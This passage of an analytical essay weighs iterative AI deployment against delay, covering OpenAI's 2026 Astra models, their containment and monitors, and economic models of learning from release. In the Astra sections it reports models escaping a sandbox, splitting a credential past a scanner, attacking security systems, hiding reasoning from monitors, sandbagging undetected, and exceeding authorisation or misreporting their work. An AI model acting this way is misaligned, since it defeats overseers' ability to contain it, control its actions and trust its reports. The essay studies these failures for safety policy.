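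Institutions responded even without a public release. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) counts at least five major initiatives between May and July to help open-source maintainers. IBM and Red Hat described theirs as a $5 billion effort involving 20,000 engineers. Public notice probably mattered as much as access, since most of the organisations that had to prepare couldn't use the model.

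Glasswing is good evidence that defenders can start adapting before the public has a system, but weaker evidence that they can finish. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and only about 200 organisations had access after the June expansion. Wider access has helped some of the others. In three weeks, businesses used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws. They could do this so quickly mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

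### What the public learns from use

User numbers don't show that the public has adapted, because someone can use a chatbot every day without learning when it invents facts. In November 2025, three years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI described the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do as "immense". If people mostly use a powerful system for simple tasks, they will learn little about its more dangerous abilities.

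Some people do learn to detect AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a person or an AI. The majority vote of five frequent users, who had no special training, was wrong about only one article. Supporters of release hope for this sort of adaptation. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI, so these five may already have been unusually attentive readers, and they aren't a representative sample of the general public.

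*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some students were given an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Their practice scores were 48 percent higher than those of students without it, but after the chatbot was taken away, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so the effect depended on the tool's design as well as on exposure.

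Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In procedures without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

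### How dependence could weaken adaptation

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, offers a mathematical account of how such losses could become permanent. People build the capacity to adapt by exploring, which includes diagnosing problems, testing alternatives and correcting mistakes. Capacity z runs from 0 to 1 and changes over time according to:

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

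Here s is the amount of exploration, η is how quickly exploration builds capacity, and ρ is how quickly capacity decays without it. The exponent γ is greater than 1, so people with little capacity find it especially hard to rebuild. For example, they may have no mentors left. Exploration falls if AI gives people answers, but it can rise if AI helps them compare possible answers.

In Battu's example, γ is 2, and AI use is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Exploration starts at 0.85 and falls by 0.06 for each 0.1 increase in AI use. When use is 0.5, a capable society settles at a capacity of about 0.71. When use is above about 0.58, no positive level of capacity is stable and capacity drifts towards zero, so a small increase in use can cause a very large loss.

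Withdrawing the AI doesn't necessarily restore the capacity people have lost. If capacity has fallen far enough, it keeps falling even after people stop using the AI, and only deliberate retraining can reverse the decline. With Battu's illustrative numbers, this happens only once capacity is below about 0.05, so a society that withdrew the AI earlier would recover. Nobody has measured where a real threshold might lie.

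*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces those contributions, institutions will have less reason to respond to human interests, even if no AI system rebels. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions might lose business to one that doesn't. Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar process, in which AI systems produce work that people can no longer check, so institutions come to rely on AI auditors as well.

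Gradual release gives people time to adjust, which is the usual argument for it, but they can also adjust by accepting each loss of control, much as organisations come to treat warning signs as routine. The institutions that should notice the danger may already depend on the systems they oversee. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly a theoretical argument. The loss of control it describes could also follow from private use inside companies and governments, so withholding AI from the public wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

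### Whether release speeds up competitors

A release can also shorten the time available to adapt, by showing competitors what is possible and what customers will pay for. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft announced one for its Bing search engine the next day. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

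This sequence is fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT led other companies to release products sooner, but weaker evidence that it sped up progress in the underlying technology, since Google and Anthropic already had capable models. The investment that followed probably did speed up that progress, but it is hard to say by how much. Epoch's index began rising faster only in 2024, and new training methods may account for much of that acceleration.

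OpenAI took the concern seriously enough to ask forecasters about GPT-4. According to the model's system card, published in March 2023, they predicted that delaying the release by another six months and publicising it more quietly would reduce the acceleration of the AI race. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month anyway. The forecasters could have been wrong, but they had told the company that releasing it then would probably speed up the race.

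Under the rate condition, a public release helps only if it shortens the time society needs to adapt by more than it shortens the buffer, the time before the ability spreads. Suppose that without a release, society would need 14 months to adapt and have a buffer of 12, so it would finish two months late. If release cut adaptation to 8 months and the buffer to 9, society would finish a month early. If release cut the buffer to 9 months but adaptation only to 12, society would finish three months late.

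Restricted release may shorten the buffer less than public release, because competitors can't use the system or study its answers, though they can still read the announcement. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's own restricted programmes for cyber defenders came after the launch of Mythos Preview, which few people outside Anthropic's chosen partners had been able to use.

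## How developers narrow or withhold release when a premise fails

A developer that doubts one of the premises behind iterative deployment can reduce the danger while still learning something from use. In 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted some abilities to selected users, let only its own staff use one model, and shelved another.

Under restricted release, the developer still sees how skilled outsiders use a system and try to abuse it. The selected users can also adapt, as the partners in Project Glasswing did. The developer no longer has to assume that the public will adapt in time, since most people can't use the system yet. But the developer learns little about how ordinary people would use it.

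When a system is limited to internal use, only employees have access, but they can still discover a lot, as OpenAI did with the long-running model whose internal access it paused. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated environment) and posted them there. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential in two to get it through. OpenAI turned such failures into new tests and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because each action can look acceptable by itself. It then restored limited access.

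Internal use requires containment, though it doesn't require the public to adapt or customers to recover from the model's mistakes. Containment failed here. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but several people competing on the benchmark had already seen the method and used it.

Employees are also unusual users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that findings from internal use may not apply elsewhere because they reflect how its researchers work, and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. If staff ran 100,000 tasks a day, a failure occurring once in 10 million tasks would appear about once every 100 days. Safeguards that block bad actions also hide what the model would have done next.

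A developer that shelves a model instead of releasing it learns only from tests, training records and whatever internal use it allows. It no longer has to assume that failures after release would be recoverable. But if it plans to build a replacement, it still needs a continuity belief, because what it learned from the shelved model has to apply to the next one.

### GPT-6 Astra

In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on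 the computer when the browser opened a file.

OpenAI responded differently to two ways this ability could cause harm. Attackers might use Astra, so the company first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit, code that demonstrates a flaw. Astra might also take harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Restricting who can use the model does little to prevent that, so OpenAI relied on training and on monitors that can stop the model while it works.

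OpenAI restricted access to one ability while releasing the system broadly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in the Daybreak programme got Astra first, on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days.

OpenAI had some evidence that Astra would behave better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave each model the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face breach and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. In tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request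 in 12, so OpenAI needed other layers of protection to catch those.

OpenAI released Astra, which seemed better behaved than Sol but was harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without being detected. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

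Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the coming release in a post that ANI reported on 2 September. He wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI and that OpenAI was slowing later models as needed for safety work, but he believed the world needs to understand "how models perform in the real world". This is the argument from learning by doing, applied to a model that OpenAI had just placed in its most dangerous class. Altman didn't apply it to every ability, since OpenAI was withholding the strongest cyber tools from the public. He also gave a reason he called more important, that the world will need aligned AI to manage the later stages of the transition. Someone could accept that reason and still think public release teaches developers very little.

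### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. Both are alignment faults, and a developer that lets a model work alone relies on it to follow limits and report honestly.

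OpenAI never reversed its decision to shelve GPT-6.1, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that developers and Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers could use it the same day. According to the system card, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. The replacement therefore did worse than the model OpenAI was already selling on one of the two grounds for shelving GPT-6.1, which makes the stated reason for that decision harder to interpret. The published comparison doesn't rule out that GPT-6.1 was much worse still.

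GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when researchers were testing it, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He is probably right that the scores are less trustworthy, though it's hard to say by how much.

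OpenAI relaxed some restrictions during these months and tightened others. Astra went from selected organisations to paying customers almost at once. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the November models came with stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI said might hinder some legitimate security research. The company had also adjusted what the models refuse after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well. It announced a separate security product, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. Meanwhile, customers gained access to a model with a new kind of dangerous ability: GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released outside the company at the "High" level for AI self-improvement, the level below Critical.

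### Safeguards from training to public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company tries to contain the model. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and watches it closely. During external deployment, when the model has many more users, the company guards against both misuse and misalignment. Unlike GPT-2's staged release, which put out a larger model at each stage, this approach moves the same model from one group of users to the next.

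IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, behind several layers of isolation, because the Hugging Face breach had shown that a sandbox alone couldn't contain them. It also describes Control Room, a system that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built Control Room into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built an off switch for its own experiment.

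A fast switch helps only after somebody decides to use it. In July, OpenAI's security alert came eight days after its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, a delay that makes the switch's 35 seconds negligible. The new monitoring therefore matters more than the switch, but models are becoming harder to monitor.

When a model moves from research to internal deployment, employees can let it use the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. With this access, an employee's copy might be able to do more damage than a customer's, even though far fewer people use it. OpenAI had already written in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

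External deployment can also be hard to reverse, even when OpenAI keeps the weights, because another developer can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the copy may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Switching off the original doesn't remove the copy. Attackers learn most from a model's hidden reasoning, so OpenAI tested how often they could recover it. Their success rate averaged 54 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. The improvement came more than two months after GPT-6 Astra's release, and it doesn't prevent distillation from ordinary answers.

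### What the stated reasons reveal

OpenAI explained each of these decisions in terms of particular models or safeguards:

| Decision | Reason OpenAI gave | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Delay parts of Astra's development | Internal work was becoming riskier and safeguards had to catch up | Containment and monitoring |
| Limit Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Attackers could use them against well-protected systems | Containment of misuse |
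| Release the rest of Astra | It respected limits better than Sol and had stronger safeguards | Alignment and monitoring |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | It didn't stay within its authorisation or report its work well enough | Alignment |
| Train advanced models offline | A sandbox alone had failed to hold them | Containment |
| Strengthen protection of hidden reasoning | Others could copy abilities without the safeguards | Reversibility |

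None of these reasons is a changed estimate of the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI came closest when it judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it gave no figure and was discussing only one model. The reasons can still affect that estimate, since someone who loses confidence in a company's monitors should usually think a disaster more likely.

The missing figure is weak evidence that probability played no part. Suppose OpenAI's leaders had privately raised their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent after July. They would probably still have talked about monitors and sandboxes, because engineers can improve those and because a published estimate could be cited in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said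 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". If OpenAI would withhold the figure either way, its silence barely helps an outsider tell which account is true.

Commercial motives may also have influenced OpenAI's decisions. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared only about sales. It released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The debut and the fundraising gave OpenAI reasons to want a release, but they don't show that it rushed GPT-6.2.

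The timing of OpenAI's decisions is more informative than the explanations for them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released the next version about seven weeks later. Its general estimate of the probability of catastrophe is unlikely to have risen and then fallen enough in that time to explain both decisions. Differences between the models or their safeguards are more plausible explanations, as are commercial pressures. But a steady estimate could still have determined how good a model had to be before OpenAI would release it. With an estimate of 1 percent, OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra and corrected its faults afterwards.

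### Proof before each threshold

On 30 November OpenAI proposed a stricter rule. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a well-aligned system could be hard to control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. According to Anews, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

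OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct next piece a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. If it improved to one in five, its perplexity would fall to 5.

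The measure has serious weaknesses for this purpose. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. The company proposes other tests alongside perplexity, but leaves open who would enforce the limits.

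Below a threshold, the proposal is compatible with iterative deployment, because a developer could go on releasing systems in steps and learning from them. At the threshold, the developer has to stop unless it can show that its safeguards are good enough, whereas Brundage had feared a rule under which anyone who wanted a delay would need overwhelming evidence of danger. The requirement also applies to building a system, not only to releasing it, which makes it closer to a conditional pause on development than to iterative deployment. OpenAI had already moved in this direction for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a "safety case", a full evidence-based argument about risk of the kind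 used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

Proof in advance is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's usual reason for releasing models. In July the company wrote that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If so, a developer can't prove before a step that the next model will behave well, but it might be able to prove that it would notice bad behaviour and stop it in time. Monitoring would then be a sensible first threshold, because a monitor can catch some failures that nobody predicted.

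Even the narrower proof needs a continuity belief, because the developer has to test its monitors on existing models before it builds the next one. OpenAI says that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. Its recent experience supports the warning, since GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 13 days before it proposed making monitoring the first threshold. It hasn't said what level of monitoring would be enough, so nobody can tell whether that model would have passed.

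Someone also has to check a developer's evidence of safety. In November OpenAI appointed four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess parts of its safety work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time.

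The proposal also depends on what competitors do. InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its September pause as costly and said it had made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Shared thresholds would make pausing less of a disadvantage if every leading developer had to meet them. If only OpenAI had to, a rival with weaker safeguards could release a similar system first.

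## Economic models of learning from release and from delay

A developer that has to prove its safeguards before the next step may need evidence it can get only by releasing a system, in which case it learns nothing by waiting. If laboratory tests or the passage of time can provide the evidence, the only loss from waiting is the benefits people would have had from the system in the meantime. Economic models of this choice show which beliefs favour early release and how much the choice depends on the probability of harm.

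The simplest model is by the economist Joshua Gans, who argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans 2025) that the case for delay depends heavily on how regulators learn about harm. A January 2024 draft with the same title (Gans 2024) gives the derivations, but three of its printed results don't follow from its assumptions.

### Gans's two-period model

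A planner decides how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, from 0 (nowhere) to 1 (everywhere). Adoption at level x brings a benefit of bx in each period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, in which case it also does damage of dx. Because d is larger than b, the planner would never knowingly adopt harmful AI. The planner multiplies second-period results by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

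Learning by doing enters through one assumption. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability x. Universal adoption therefore always reveals the harm, and zero adoption never does. The model has no false alarms. After a first period without bad news, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of harm to

μ′ = μ(1 − x) / (1 − μx)

A planner who starts with an estimate of 20 percent and adopts AI in half the economy lowers that estimate to about 11 percent if the first period passes without a disaster.

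Suppose first that adoption is reversible, so the planner can stop using AI in the second period. Full adoption in the first period is then worth

V(1) = (b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b

The first term is the expected result of the first period. The second is the benefit of carrying on, which the planner does only if AI turns out to be safe. The planner never gains from a half measure here. If a little adoption is worth having, more is worth having too, and a pessimistic planner who adopts only a little pays for some harm without learning enough to continue. Full adoption beats none when

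μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

The draft's formula for the cutoff has an incorrect denominator, d − δb. With b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9, it gives a cutoff of about 46 percent when the correct value is about 32 percent, which makes the case for release look stronger than it is.

A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if b exceeded μd, which in this example means a probability of harm below 20 percent. Between 20 and 32 percent, a planner who can learn from adopting AI still adopts it, accepting an expected loss in the first period. At 25 percent, that expected loss is 0.25 and the expected gain in the second period is about 0.68.

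### When adoption can't be reversed

Now suppose that whatever the planner adopts in the first period has to stay. A school system that has reorganised itself around AI tutors might be in this position. The planner can still refuse to extend AI to the rest of the economy after bad news. If a quiet first period would persuade the planner to adopt AI everywhere, first-period adoption of x is worth

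V(x) = (x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is what the planner would expect from adopting x now and everything later without learning anything. The second part, μx(1 − x)(d − b), is the value of learning. With probability μx, AI is harmful and the planner finds out, and can then protect the remaining share, 1 − x, saving d − b on each unit. The value of learning is largest at x = 1/2, because the planner learns little when adoption is low and has little left to protect when it is high.

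Setting the derivative to zero gives the best level of adoption:

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b))

An optimist, for whom b exceeds μd, adopts AI in more than half the economy, while a pessimist adopts it in less than half. The formula printed in the draft has the wrong numerator. At μ = 18 percent it gives 72 percent adoption, while the correct formula gives 58 percent.

Full adoption is best up to a probability of harm of b/(d + δ(d − b)), which is 11.6 percent in the example. This cutoff is correct in the draft, but the upper cutoff of 26.9 percent for partial adoption is wrong because the draft omits the comparison with adopting nothing. Adopting nothing is better above about 23.1 percent, where the best choice drops abruptly from about 41 percent adoption to zero. Between 20 and 23.1 percent, a pessimist still adopts some AI irreversibly in order to learn.

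### Learning in the laboratory

Gans contrasts this with lab learning, an assumption he takes from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023). Here the planner discovers harm with a fixed probability λ, no matter how little AI people use, so learning gives the planner no reason to adopt AI early.

If adoption is reversible, the first-period choice doesn't affect the second period at all, and the planner adopts AI whenever b exceeds μd. If adoption is irreversible, the planner adopts in the first period only when

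μ < b / (d + δλ(d − b))

The extra term in the denominator is the value of waiting. A planner who waits can still reject AI if the laboratory finds harm. With a detection chance of one half, this cutoff is 14.7 percent.

The table shows first-period adoption for b = 1, d = 5, δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5:

| Assumptions | μ = 5% | μ = 18% | μ = 50% | Where the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, learning by doing | Full | Full | None | Full to none at 32.2% |
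| Reversible, lab learning | Full | Full | None | Full to none at 20% |
| Irreversible, learning by doing | Full | 58% | None | Partial from 11.6%, none above 23.1% |
| Irreversible, lab learning | Full | None | None | Full to none at 14.7% |

Three planners who all put the probability of harm at 18 percent choose different policies because their premises differ. One adopts AI everywhere, another in a little over half the economy, and the third nowhere. At 5 percent, the benefits are large enough that all three adopt fully. At 50 percent, none of them adopts at all, and even a planner who waits for a clean laboratory result then puts the probability of harm at 33 percent, which is too high to begin adoption in the second period.

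The probability matters in the middle as well. A planner who expects irreversible adoption and lab learning goes from full adoption to none when the estimate rises from 14 to 15 percent. The highest cutoff for full adoption is always less than (1 + δ)² times the lowest, and therefore less than four times the lowest. Moving from the least favourable of these premises to the most favourable therefore never strengthens the case for full adoption more than cutting the probability of harm to a quarter would. People's estimates of the probability of catastrophe often differ by more than a factor of four, so in this model disagreement about the probability can easily outweigh disagreement about how people learn.

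The model also allows a comparison of the two ways of learning, which matters because real developers can use both. At 18 percent with irreversible adoption, waiting for laboratory results is worth 0.41b and learning by doing is worth 0.31b. Laboratory testing is worth more, even though it misses half of all harmful systems, because it doesn't commit anyone to using one. It would need to catch only about a third of them to match release.

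Gans thinks laboratory tests work best where a process behaves the same in use as in the test, as with drugs or building materials, and are less reliable where people change their behaviour in response to AI. A trial might show that chatbots make school assessment harder and demotivate students, but it could easily miss new ways of learning that develop over several years. Relying on the trial could then delay a system that would have done more good than harm.

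Gans also finds that policies to reduce damage can partly substitute for learning by doing. If schools could quickly repair any harm from chatbots, finding out about it early would be worth less. Such policies lower only the part of adoption driven by learning. A smaller d also makes early use less risky, especially when adoption is reversible. Reducing d from 5 to 3 raises the reversible cutoff from 32 to 49 percent.

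### Reversible adoption and recoverable harm

"Reversible" in this model means only that the planner can stop using AI in the second period. The planner still bears the damage from the first.

This makes little difference when d is 5 but a great deal when d is 1,000. With d at 1,000, the cutoff for full, reversible adoption is 1.9/1,000.9, or about 0.2 percent, and all the other cutoffs in the table fall to 0.12 percent or less. Someone who puts the probability of harm at 5 percent would therefore refuse to release even when adoption is reversible and release is the only way to learn. The same holds under every premise for anyone whose estimate is in the moderate range of 5 to 30 percent.

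The result partly reflects the model's short horizon. If the second period stood for 20 periods of benefits instead of 0.9, the reversible cutoff would rise to about 2 percent, still below the moderate range. Gans has in mind harms that are "not unprecedented in recent history", such as lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and doesn't claim that his argument extends to extinction.

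Supporters of iterative deployment can answer that early failures will do much less damage than later ones. The model can represent this if d₁ is the damage in the first period and d₂ the damage in the second. Full, reversible adoption is then worthwhile when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d₁ + δb)

The condition no longer depends on the later damage d₂, because full adoption reveals every harmful system in the first period and the planner always withdraws it before the larger damage can occur. With d₁ = 5 and d₂ = 1,000, the cutoff is again 32 percent. In this model, harm is therefore recoverable only if the planner can reverse adoption and the first-period damage is small enough to bear. If adoption is irreversible, d₂ matters again, and the best choice at 18 percent is no adoption.

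This is the strongest version of the argument for release, and it relies on early use revealing almost every harmful system. Suppose that full adoption reveals 99 percent of them. A planner who starts with an 18 percent probability of harm and sees no failures in the first period still puts that probability at about 0.22 percent. Since d₂ is 1,000 times the benefit, continuing would cause roughly 2.2 units of expected damage for each unit of benefit, so the planner should withdraw the system even though nothing has gone wrong. Continuing would be justified only if the first period revealed more than 99.5 percent of harmful systems. Soares and Yudkowsky worry about a system that hides its faults until it is powerful, which would make that impossible.

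### When time does the teaching

Acemoglu and Lensman's own model covers an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes at a random date, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. While no disaster occurs, the probability μ that one will ever come falls at the rate

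dμ/dt = −rμ(1 − μ)

Here r is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. In the main example r is 0.05 per year, so the average wait is 20 years. The starting probability that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because Acemoglu and Lensman also want to include lesser misuses. It falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40.

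Their planner should switch sectors over gradually, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In the example, half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back after a disaster, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, adoption starts slowly and takes about 40 years. Their formula implies that about 3 percent of sectors should have switched after 20 years, 29 percent after 30 and 78 percent after 40.

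If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, the planner should take longer, almost 60 years. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume damage grows with capability, because a system that is better at useful work is also better at harmful work. Faster growth also makes a few years of delay matter less compared with the benefits that come later.

This result depends heavily on how damage grows as the technology improves. The *Online Appendix* to the published article (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also includes a version of the model in which damage stays constant. In that version, adoption is much quicker, and faster growth speeds it up. The model still produces gradual adoption when sectors differ in how productive the new technology is and how hard it is to reverse.

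The model supports release in steps for a different reason from OpenAI's. The planner learns only as time passes, not from the releases themselves. Releasing in steps limits how many sectors are unable to stop using the technology if a disaster happens. Someone could therefore favour gradual release while rejecting the claim that developers learn from it, though the pace would be far slower than one major model every few months.

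The weakest assumption is that the timing of a disaster doesn't depend on how many people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it as a simplification, because people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology has spread. This is plausible for faults that researchers can find by study. It doesn't hold for harms that arise only from mass use, because an unused technology would cause none of them whether it was dangerous or safe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, or might increase the risk, and suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors could be worthwhile.

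They also explain that a company left to itself would adopt the technology earlier than the planner would, because it bears only part of the damage. Companies can also adopt it for the wrong uses first, since the most profitable uses may be among the most harmful to everyone else. One remedy they consider is to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time while letting the others use it. This resembles restricted release, except that the regulator limits what the technology is used for rather than who can use it.

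### Testing on a limited number of users

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider an option between full release and delay, which they call beta testing. A developer can release its system to some users in the first period and decide in the second whether to release it to everyone. This is learning by doing on a scale that the developer or regulator chooses.

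In their model a test on n users produces useful information with probability (n/κ)^α. Here κ is the number of users at which the information becomes certain. The exponent α is less than 1, so the first users teach the developer more than later ones. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, the best policy is to release the system to everyone at once. Otherwise the best size for the test is

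n = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. N is the whole population, and Λ compares the expected future gain from the information with the immediate expected loss from each test user.

For example, suppose the population is 100 million, a test on 1 million people would always be informative, and α is 0.5. If Λ is 0.01, the best test has 250,000 users. If the expected loss per user doubles, Λ falls to 0.005 and the best test has 62,500 users. A higher probability of harm can therefore make a release much smaller without cancelling it. Most of Gans's cases don't allow this because the choice in them is all or nothing.

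A regulator would choose a smaller test than the developer, because the developer ignores much of the harm to other people and may be too optimistic about the rest. The usual economic remedy is to tax the developer for the harm it causes. That works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but a developer that expects no harm also expects to pay no tax. The regulator could instead tax expected harm, with a correction for the developer's optimism. But it can't observe what the developer believes, and the developer would gain by pretending to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should cap the size of the test and then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. Both decisions rest on the regulator's estimate of the risk.

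They quote Sam Altman's view that the way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". In their model, developers can learn from use, but the best amount to ship may be small. They also point to Project Glasswing as a test of this kind, though it fits only partly, since Anthropic meant it mainly to give defenders a head start. They recall that when they first presented the paper, people often thought it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about risks to society, although OpenAI had done so with GPT-2 in 2019.

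The result depends on reversibility. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a system withdrawn after the first period does no further harm. They represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. Information then has no value, and the regulator approves any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harm. This is cruder than Gans's treatment, in which a planner who has irreversibly adopted AI in part of the economy can still protect the rest. In practice, a limited test would often still be useful even if it affected the test users permanently.

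Both models also assume that harm grows in proportion to use, so a test on 1 percent of the population does 1 percent of the damage of a full release. That seems reasonable for bad advice or addictive design, but it fails for an AI agent that can act beyond its users, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If a single running copy can do all the damage, a smaller test reduces what the developer learns from users but reduces the harm much less.

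### A limit on the speed of scaling

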